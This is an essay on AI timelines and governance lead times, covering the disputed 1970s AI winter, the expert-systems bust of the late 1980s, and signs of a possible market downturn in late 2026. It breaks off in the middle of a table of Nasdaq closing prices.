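# AI winter or imminent breakthrough: why timing matters for AI governance and safety

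## What is being timed, and why stewardship depends on it

AI governance shapes artificial intelligence through laws, standards and institutions. AI safety is the technical research that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. People in both fields have to choose what to do now without knowing whether very large advances are close or a long downturn is coming, and in November 2026 they had signs of both. The Straits Times reported that on 20 November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers posed more than 160 years ago, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude (*Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). On the same day the Nasdaq composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.3% in a sell-off of AI stocks (Troise and Veiga,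 *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026).

These events are compatible. The proof showed something that an AI system can do, while a share price reflects expectations of future profits. Troise and Veiga describe worries about money and politics. Investors thought the companies' market values and spending were too high, and candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres had just won elections. Neither worry implies that the systems had stopped improving. Anyone who asks how much time is left therefore has to specify which event they are timing.

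### Stewardship, timelines, AGI and compute

Stewardship means steering AI development and use responsibly, whoever does it. A government office does this when it tests new models, a company when it holds back a release because the tests went badly, and a foundation when it pays for safety research. Stewards who agree about the future can still disagree about what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that two people with identical forecasts may weigh the risks differently and face different limits on how fast they can act.

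A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive. It is best given as a spread of probabilities over years, since a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. Most timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues mainly use this definition, which is close to the one in OpenAI's charter. The definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most".

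Other definitions describe different events. One is AI that can carry out all or nearly all of AI research, which matters for safety because each generation of systems could then speed up the next. Another, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

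The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of human labour, the median date was 2116, so a minister could be given either date from the same survey. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including the time needed to put the machines to work. But respondents were instructed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so much of the 69-year gap seems to come from how the questions were phrased.

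Some people who work on policy would rather drop the general threshold. In a discussion of AGI risk written up by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), participants argued that definitions built on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) serve national security badly. They wanted to know when AI could automate a substantial part of research and development, work alone over long periods, or shift military outcomes. This approach helps stewards because each of those abilities would change a particular decision.

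Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. It comes up in almost every discussion of timing because outsiders can observe it more easily than ability. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs of early 2026 at between $100 million and $1 billion. Regulators use compute for the same reason. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. Compute is a crude stand-in for ability because the same amount can produce systems of quite different ability, developers can design their training to stay just under a limit, and they often keep the figures to themselves.

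### Three dates

Even with a definition fixed, a timeline can refer to three different moments, and Sarma and colleagues separate them:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment:** the ability is part of widely used products or workflows, though the broad effects on society have yet to appear.
- **Transformation:** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states.

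Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

There is little evidence on how far apart the dates lie. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and they warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. But ChatGPT only shows that people can start using a new capability very soon after it exists. The delay with electricity came after adoption, while factories were learning to organise production around the new motors, and the number of ChatGPT users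 is little guide to how long that stage will take for AI. In early 2026 AI tools were making some workers more productive, but there was no visible effect yet on the statistics for whole economies. Unlike a motor, though, a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment, which weakens the comparison with electricity at every step.

The capability date may pass without anyone outside the company noticing. The Riemann proof was unusually easy to check because it came as computer code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. No such check exists for most of the abilities that worry stewards. For example, it is hard to establish in a laboratory whether a model could run a long cyberattack against a defended network.

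The date a steward should care about depends on the harm. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not it is on sale, which may be well before AGI on any definition. A labour ministry can wait for a later signal before taking some measures, because lost jobs and falling wages show up in data it already collects, but it has to start others earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes, portable benefits and the budget for higher unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a ministry that begins only when the layoffs do will leave workers unprotected for much of the transition.

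### Lead times

The ministry's problem is lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and that measure taking effect. Lead times for the main tools of stewardship range from months to well over a decade.

The usual training for a research career is a doctorate, which takes five or six years in the United States, so a student who starts one in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031 or 2032. A funder who wants more safety researchers sooner has to persuade people with other specialities to switch.

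The British government took that route in November 2023, when it set up a public body, the AI Security Institute, to evaluate AI models. The institute's first public account of trends in the most capable systems drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute had over 30 technical staff at an early stage, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and later reported more than 100. Two years is fast for a new public body, and it was possible because companies and universities had already trained the staff. If a dozen countries tried to do the same at once, they would be competing for the same few people.

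Laws take longer, and the technology they regulate can change before they take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal had lacked.

Treaties vary most in how long they take. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, but the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't open for signature until 1993 and entered into force in 1997. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer took just over two years, from the start of formal negotiations in December 1986 to entry into force in January 1989, though it built on a framework convention that states had already signed.

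Lead times can also add up. A law that requires testing before release does little until there are testers, and the testers need training and access to the models.

A measure that takes L years has to start at least L years before it is needed. If a law takes three years and the dangerous ability arrives in 2031, work on the law has to start by 2028. Nobody knows the arrival date, so in practice the steward is choosing how much risk of being late to accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ability has a 20% chance of arriving within three years and a 35% chance of arriving within five. Starting the law today carries a 20% risk that it comes too late, and waiting two years raises the risk to 35%. Whether the lower risk justifies starting today depends on the downsides of the law if it turns out to be early.

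### The basic argument

Put together, this gives the argument behind most writing on timing and AI policy:

1. Many safeguards have lead times of years, so stewards have to start them before the capability they are meant for arrives.
2. The date of arrival is uncertain.
3. Being late and being early both have costs, and the costs differ in size.
4. So what stewards should do now depends on what they believe about timing.

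People dispute every line of this argument. One objection to premise 1 is that lead times are partly a matter of choice, because governments in an emergency can move much faster than usual. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal processes. That would save time, but those processes include the checks that catch bad policy. Lead times may also be too long for some measures to help. When Sarma and colleagues were writing their report in early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, many of the preparations in the report would mature too late. A long lead time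 is a reason to start a measure early only if it can still be ready in time, and otherwise a reason to choose a quicker one.

Premise 2 assumes that there is one event with a date. AI abilities are uneven, and a system can write expert code while failing at simple physical reasoning. Critics argue that if abilities stay uneven, AGI is the wrong thing to forecast, and stewards face many smaller arrivals on different dates. The premise can also leave out the possibility of another AI winter (a long fall in funding for, and belief in, AI research). Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue at some rate. They accept that a winter remains plausible and list possible causes: a technical plateau, shortages of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. However, they do not develop the scenario in detail. With share prices falling in December 2026,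 a steward can hardly ignore it.

The disagreement over premise 3 is about whether it is worse for a dangerous capability to arrive without safeguards or to spend years of rulemaking and money on something that fails to appear.

The conclusion also has opponents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. Sarma and colleagues similarly list investments they consider worth making whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise inside government and the capacity to evaluate models. If enough good measures are worth taking on any timeline, stewards can pursue them and leave the forecasting to others. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the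 best course of action depends on when transformative AI arrives.

Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations in the exercises depended on how much time they believed was available, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. This is some evidence that advisers think timing matters, though they may have been wrong to reason that way. Still, budgets and expert staff are limited, so a measure worth having whatever the date can deserve a different share of this year's money depending on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

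## What an AI winter is: the disputed 1970s and the bust of the late 1980s

In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, during a boom. Large companies were setting up AI groups, new firms were selling AI software, and the American, Japanese and British governments were paying for big research programmes. One panel was nevertheless called "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened it by describing a worst case for the next five years, in which the US military's main AI programme would collapse, Japan's government would abandon its own, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurry to rename their projects. Some people already called this condition the "AI winter", a play on the nuclear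 winter that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war. McDermott said he didn't think this worst case was likely, according to the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

The panellists disagreed about whether and how disappointment would lead to a loss of money. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought it would happen through big business. Firms such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon were filling AI groups with people who had barely trained in the field. When those groups fell short of the firms' hopes, company presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (a different McDermott) doubted this. He thought customers who received a program that was useful but less impressive than they had imagined would adjust their expectations and keep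 paying. Ron Ohlander, representing DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government money would last, because it is hard to start and tends to continue once started.

### Belief, funding, people and output

Drew McDermott's scenario mixes several things that can change separately:

- **Belief:** whether sponsors, other scientists and the public expect AI research to deliver.
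- **Funding:** how much money governments, companies and investors put into it.
- **People:** how many researchers and students work in the field.
- **Technical output:** what new methods and working systems they produce.

An AI winter is a long fall in funding for AI and belief in it, after the field has disappointed expectations. The definition leaves out people and output so that we can ask separately whether they fell too. A funding cut that legislators make for unrelated reasons doesn't count, however severe it is. Neither does one bad year, though nobody has settled how many years make a fall "long". Anyone who claims that a winter happened also has to say where and in which branch of research, because funding can disappear in one place while it grows in another.

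Most histories list two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Historians agree about the later one. The evidence for the earlier one comes from three separate events: an American report on machine translation, a British report on AI as a whole, and a change in US law.

### Machine translation after 1966

By 1964, the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been paying for research on computer translation, chiefly from Russian, for about a decade. That year, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), gives two reasons an agency could support such work. The research might be interesting science that bore on the agency's mission, or it might promise early savings or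 better performance. The committee decided that the sponsors had mostly paid for the practical benefits, so it judged the work on those.

Machine translation did badly by that test. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reports that the government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month, so the committee saw no shortage to relieve. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for printing, while outside contractors needed at least 65 days. Uncorrected output was quicker to produce, but the committee thought readers would need twice as long to read it, and calculated that a human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

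Substantial US funding for machine translation ended for some twenty years. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in the field was something to keep quiet about. American machine translation had a winter by the definition above, because funding and belief both fell for a long time after results had disappointed the sponsors.

But the report wasn't the only cause. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no money since 1963. Other projects continued, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. Hutchins also criticizes the report's evidence. The committee compared general systems, some still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration designed around a small set of sentences, and concluded that the earlier output was more readable. Its often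 repeated figure of $20 million in government spending included conferences, computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate.

The committee also wanted some research on language and computers to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers. The academy's science policy committee had asked him for this statement because it feared sponsors who read only the report would cut basic research along with the translation projects.

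### The Lighthill report

The British episode began when the Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked on AI. Lighthill explained in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) that the council already had specialist advice and also wanted an outsider's view. He spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers.

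Historians doubt that the request was so open-minded. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, where he writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. But a steer need not have settled the verdict in advance, and Agar offers another explanation for the report's severity. Lighthill had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might have reached much the same view without any prompting.

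Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or machines that replace people at specific tasks such as recognising printed characters. Category C was the use of computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted of building robots and programs that imitated general human abilities in simplified settings, such as a table top with coloured blocks. He found respectable work in A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for. He found progress in B so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

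Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, the number of combinations a program may have to consider grows far faster. A program that can choose among ten actions at each step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps. Faster computers help little against this growth. He observed that programs coped only when their programmers had supplied much human knowledge about the particular problem, so success with one problem didn't carry over to the next. He also thought it fair to compare the field's earlier predictions with what had followed, since respected scientists were still making similar ones. Some had written to him in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

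Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an account by a Royal Society archivist. An overview accompanying the online text of the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982.

Edinburgh had internal troubles before Lighthill wrote his report. According to Bushell, the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the department's routine administration, left in 1970, and the remaining researchers quarrelled over who should take on that work and who could use the computers. One of the department's leading scientists, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, then sided with Lighthill. Research continued there, and in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh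 to flourish, because the university reorganised the work and Michie moved to the sidelines. He was defending his own record, and his claim is hard to reconcile with a decade of lost confidence among grant funders.

### Whether there was a general winter in the 1970s

The older account extends the British story to the rest of the world. Senator (2026) still gives a brief version of it in *Implications for AI Research*, dating the first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and using the Lighthill report as its marker.

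In the United States, the most important change came in 1973, when Congress prohibited the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) from funding work without a direct relation to military needs. According to Haigh, legislators were worried, in the wake of the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research. The law applied to every science that ARPA supported, so it was not a judgement on AI. During the 1960s, ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world together, without requiring formal competition or specific results. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. The law made the field's largest sponsor more demanding just as Lighthill's criticisms were circulating, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's report caused any international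 collapse in funding.

Haigh's own evidence includes the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. It had grown by about 23% a year, slightly faster than in the four years before Lighthill. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language publications during the 1970s.

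These figures rule out a mass departure from the field. They are much weaker evidence about funding, because anyone in the ACM could join SIGART, including students and programmers who did no research, and a membership fee is a small commitment compared with a grant. Counting phrases is a poor way to measure belief in AI because a book that attacks AI mentions it as often as one that praises it. Yearly data on research grants would be a better test, but Haigh, who calls his figures a first step, doesn't provide it.

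The comparison with the ACM may also make AI look stronger than it was, because computing was expanding very fast at universities. In his next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81, growth of about 20% a year. By that measure, AI was roughly keeping its share of a fast-growing discipline, which is still far from a winter.

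The evidence for a winter across AI as a whole in the 1970s is weak, but some researchers did have a bad decade. The older view holds for basic AI research in Britain, and something like it holds for American machine translation, where the decline had begun in the 1960s. Haigh accepts that a slowdown in DARPA funding would have hit hardest at the few famous laboratories that had received it on easy terms. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why later accounts treat their experience as that of the whole field.

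### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Lighthill had criticized AI because its programs needed so much human knowledge about each problem. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, made that need the basis of a product. If a program's performance depended on the knowledge it contained, developers could interview a specialist, write down what the specialist knew and sell the result. These programs were called expert systems.

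An expert system combines a set of rules, which state what to conclude or do under certain conditions, with an inference engine, a program that applies them. The engine can work forward from the facts, using every rule whose conditions they satisfy and adding the conclusions to the facts. Or it can work backward from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would establish it and then checking whether their conditions hold. Because the engine is separate from the rules, it can be reused for another subject with a new set of rules. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and kept the engine as an empty "shell" to which others could add their own rules.

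"Knowledge engineers" interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran the system on test cases. When it made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what was wrong. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a capable professional.

The best evidence for this came from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold VAX computers. Customers could order them in many combinations, and somebody had to turn each order into a full list of compatible parts. John McDermott, the sceptic on the 1984 panel, designed a system called XCON (or R1) to do it. A rule of this type, invented for illustration, might add a connecting cable to any order that includes a disk drive but no cable for it. The first version of XCON had 480 rules. XCON removed a long stage of reviewing and testing, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved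 more than $40 million a year.

Nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems told the XCON story, partly because there were few others. At the 1984 panel, an audience member asked for more examples of systems in successful use. McDermott and colleagues record that John McDermott named several, including others at DEC, but couldn't say how regularly companies used the ones outside DEC or how much money those systems saved.

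Investors put money in before the answer was known, and Senator cites typical estimates of about $1 billion for 1985 alone. General Motors, General Electric, IBM and others built systems for their own use. New firms sold shells, consulting and the services of knowledge engineers. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used.

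Governments joined in because they feared Japanese competition. The Japanese government had launched the high-profile Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer that people could address in ordinary language. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum warned that computers would be next unless the United States invested massive public funds in expert systems, and his campaign succeeded. Britain responded to the same worries with its Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT.

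The American military's answer was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, describes it as a ten-year, $1 billion plan to develop components such as vision, speech and expert systems and eventually connect them in a machine with general, human-level intelligence. DARPA sold it to Congress by promising military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that existing AI methods were ready for large-scale use and that mainly the hardware had to improve. Lighthill had warned against this assumption a decade earlier, writing that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancels out the advantage of a faster machine.

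### How the boom ended

Companies that bought expert systems found that they also needed staff to maintain them, because the rules described a world that kept changing. When a manufacturer brings out a new model, somebody has to write new rules and check that they don't conflict with the old ones. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees maintaining its internal expert systems.

The system was probably still a bargain for DEC. Even at $150,000 per person for pay and overheads, which is a generous guess, 59 people would have cost less than $9 million a year, well below the $40 million DEC claimed to save. But DEC was a very large company that used its system on every VAX order. A smaller firm with fewer decisions to automate had much less to gain and still needed to hire specialists. These specialists were even scarcer than the experts that companies bought the systems to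 save on, and the shortage had raised their wages.

Expert systems also had limits that maintenance couldn't fix. Senator writes that they were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge and beyond it, had no common sense to fall back on, handled uncertain information badly and couldn't learn from experience. Even when they worked, they often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illness well didn't save doctors much time, since diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day.

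Lisp machines failed because their makers couldn't compete with companies such as Sun and Apollo, which sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market. These workstations soon ran AI software well enough at a much lower price. AI programs could outlast the Lisp machines by moving to other hardware. The software firm Intellicorp, for example, converted its expert system tool to run on personal computers.

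Drew McDermott's fears about Strategic Computing came true. Speech recognition advanced well, but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle. Budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part, so it is hard to say how much of the retreat was due to disappointment with AI. DARPA's managers then moved the money towards high-performance numerical computing. The renaming McDermott had feared happened too. According to Galanos, a 1989 proposal to continue the programme replaced the term "machine intelligence" with "software".

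By the end of the 1980s, investors had stopped backing AI start-ups, sales had slumped, and companies' internal AI groups could no longer count on that label to win them resources. Funding for AI and belief in it had both fallen, in business and in government, and this time the fall spread well beyond one country or one branch of the field. Haigh's slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, go too far, however, in stating that everything in McDermott's scenario had happened by 1989. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1992. By Senator's account, the best-known expert system firms lasted even longer, the Carnegie Group until a British company bought it in 1998 and Teknowledge into the 2000s.

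Schank and John McDermott were each partly right in the panel's dispute about the mechanism. Schank was right that corporate AI groups would disappoint their owners, but there is little sign that company presidents talked the Pentagon out of AI. DARPA had its own failed projects to judge by. McDermott was right about DEC, which kept paying for a useful system despite its known faults, but wrong about the many customers who gave up.

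### What went on during the winter

Sources disagree about how long this winter lasted. Senator says it ended in the mid-1990s, whereas Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Much of the difference comes from what one measures. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. In English-language publications, the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak, and still declining. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010.

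Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and junior researchers most.

Meanwhile, a good deal of AI work continued under other names. Companies kept automating decisions with rules, which they called "business logic" in the 1990s. Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" exclude this work, so they overstate how much it declined.

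Some of the most productive research had never been called AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s, in a project the company did not regard as AI. The group trained a statistical model on large amounts of text to estimate which word was likely to follow another, without trying to give the machine any understanding of grammar. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. Computers became cheaper, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream research on parsing language. By the end of the decade people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

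Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units, had a similar history. The leading AI textbooks of the early 1980s left them out or dismissed them in a couple of sentences. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Bell Labs used networks to read handwritten digits, first for postal codes. From 1996, commercial machines used the technology to read cheques. Many neural network researchers avoided the term AI, partly because of old quarrels with the people who dominated the field. Their work led to deep learning, the approach behind the AI systems of the 2010s and 2020s.

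As AI researchers lost faith in rules, they became more open to other ideas. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent knowledge as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. The standard AI textbook of the 1990s gave such methods a central place.

The winter was also regional. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh cites this to warn that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely British and American project. South Korea's growth shows that the American bust didn't spread everywhere, though one country isn't enough to show that the rest of the world escaped it.

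The number of people in AI shrank by some measures, but the field kept producing technical results, increasingly from methods that few sponsors had been excited about in 1984. The expert systems market would have been a poor guide at the time to the capabilities being developed at IBM or Bell Labs.

### Why databases thrived

Relational databases are a useful comparison because they started in much the same way. They store information in linked tables, so users can ask for any combination of it without knowing how the computer has filed it. Haigh points out that both technologies began as bold ideas that many experts thought impractical. Laboratories then built impressive prototypes, with IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, doing the crucial work on databases. The inventors of both technologies won Turing Awards, and start-ups with close ties to universities brought both to market.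 Relational databases became standard in almost every large organisation, and one of the start-ups, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

Haigh attributes the difference to skills, since most companies couldn't build up the expertise they needed to use expert systems well. Senator adds that customers didn't want empty shells, because the main expense was collecting the knowledge to put into them. A database also arrives empty, but a company fills it in the course of business, such as when clerks enter orders, and this takes no special training. Adding a rule to an expert system requires a specialist to work with an expert and write it. The cost of each additional use was therefore low for databases but stayed high for expert systems.

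Oracle and other database companies later added rule-based processing to their products, where it was one feature among many and didn't have to be profitable on its own.

### Conditions to check in a later boom

The histories suggest four conditions that made AI funding fragile. These conditions come from only a few episodes, and some were also present in good years. For example, ARPA was the dominant sponsor throughout the 1960s, when the field flourished. A boom that meets all four conditions is more fragile, but we can't use them to predict when it will end.

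American machine translation and British AI each depended on few sponsors. Three agencies paid for American machine translation and shared one advisory committee, so a single unfavourable report reached all of them. British AI depended on one research council. Even when there are many sponsors, they may be acting for the same reason, as in the 1980s, when American, British and European programmes all grew out of the fear of Japan. It therefore matters how many sponsors would stay if the largest one left. This is equally true of the present boom, in which most sponsors are private.

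Haigh argues that early AI researchers had to persuade wealthy sponsors that spectacular success was imminent, because they had little else to offer. The best-known example is Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation within 25 years. Schank told the 1984 panel that ten years earlier he had expected to solve his research problems in ten years, and that he now doubted fifty would be enough. When a promised date passes, sponsors can be disappointed even if the research is going well by ordinary standards. A steward can check what a programme has promised and by when, and whether its budget depends on keeping to that schedule.

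**Little revenue.** A field that earns money from satisfied customers can survive the loss of a major funder. Savings for users alone don't provide this protection. XCON's savings of $40 million a year went to DEC, while the firms that sold shells and Lisp machines depended on what other customers would pay, and those customers mostly saw smaller benefits. AI's value to its users should therefore be assessed separately from its suppliers' income. Renewals after the first trial also matter, because curiosity may explain the initial purchase.

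Expert systems were costly to maintain. Sellers could demonstrate a working program after a few months of interviews, but this didn't show buyers how many staff the program would need five years later. Technical progress can remove some of this work. Statistical systems, for instance, could learn from new text without anyone rewriting their rules by hand, though somebody still had to collect the text and pay for the computing. Buyers can judge a system better by the yearly cost of keeping it accurate, including the people who check its work, than by its purchase price.

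## Market crash, funding drought and technical plateau: the case for a downturn

The current AI boom has many more customers than expert systems had in the 1980s, but it also needs far more money. Whether it is fragile therefore depends on which part one expects to fail. Commentators now use "winter" to mean at least four different events.

In a market crash, the prices of AI-related shares and debt fall sharply. This can happen in a day, without any change in AI research. A funding drought is a period of years in which lenders, investors and governments provide less money for AI research, training and data centres. A technical plateau is a period in which AI systems stop gaining important abilities despite continued effort. Slow adoption means that firms and public bodies take up existing AI more slowly than its suppliers planned.

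A funding drought combined with a loss of belief would be an AI winter as defined earlier. Each of the other three can lead to one, with different likelihoods. A plateau would probably cause a crash, because investors have paid for continued progress. Inferring a plateau from a crash is much less reliable, since share prices also react to interest rates, elections and scandals.

### The dot-com crash

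The internet kept improving and spreading through the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq composite peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% by October 2002. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, yet the company made its first quarterly profit in the last quarter of 2001. The share of American adults who were online rose from about half in 2000 to about six in ten by 2002.

The telecommunications companies that had laid the cables did worse. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on how their capital spending rose sharply and a large number of bankruptcies followed. Demand eventually caught up and the networks came into use, but many of the firms that built them were gone.

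The dot-com crash shows that a market can crash without a technical plateau, but it is weaker evidence that AI would keep improving at the same speed after a crash. Optical fibre lasts for decades and could be used later with little new digging. AI chips become outdated within years, and developers have so far needed more compute for each generation of leading models. A crash that stopped new construction would therefore matter more to AI than it did to the internet.

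### The "wall" of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore writes that it improved only marginally on its predecessor in benchmarks and that many users liked talking to it less. Talk of a "wall" in AI progress spread. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian that AI could hit an unforeseen problem that nobody could solve quickly, and that a financial crash might follow. However, he thought this unlikely and expected progress to continue.

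People who said AI had hit a wall could mean either that GPT-5 was a modest step or that the whole approach would yield little further progress. The launch was evidence only for the first claim, and even that depended on which model GPT-5 was compared with. It scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the test of ten areas of cognition described earlier, but users compared it with the several models OpenAI had released in between.

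Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 restored some confidence. According to Landymore, the doubts then shifted from the industry to OpenAI's ability to lead it. The earlier alarm proved false. A year later, an AI system had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that the most advanced AI had become more capable since July, especially AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and models that anyone can download.

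One disappointing product from one company was poor evidence of a plateau, though the claim could still have been right and a plateau may yet come. A real plateau should affect several leading developers at once, last longer than the usual gap between releases, and show up in tests of difficult work as well as in users' opinions. One successful launch, such as Gemini 3's, can't rule out a plateau either.

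### Share prices in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November it closed at 24,315, which was 11.9% below that record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). This implies that the record was about 27,600.

| Date (2026) | Nasdaq close | Change on the day | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | −5.5% | 12% |
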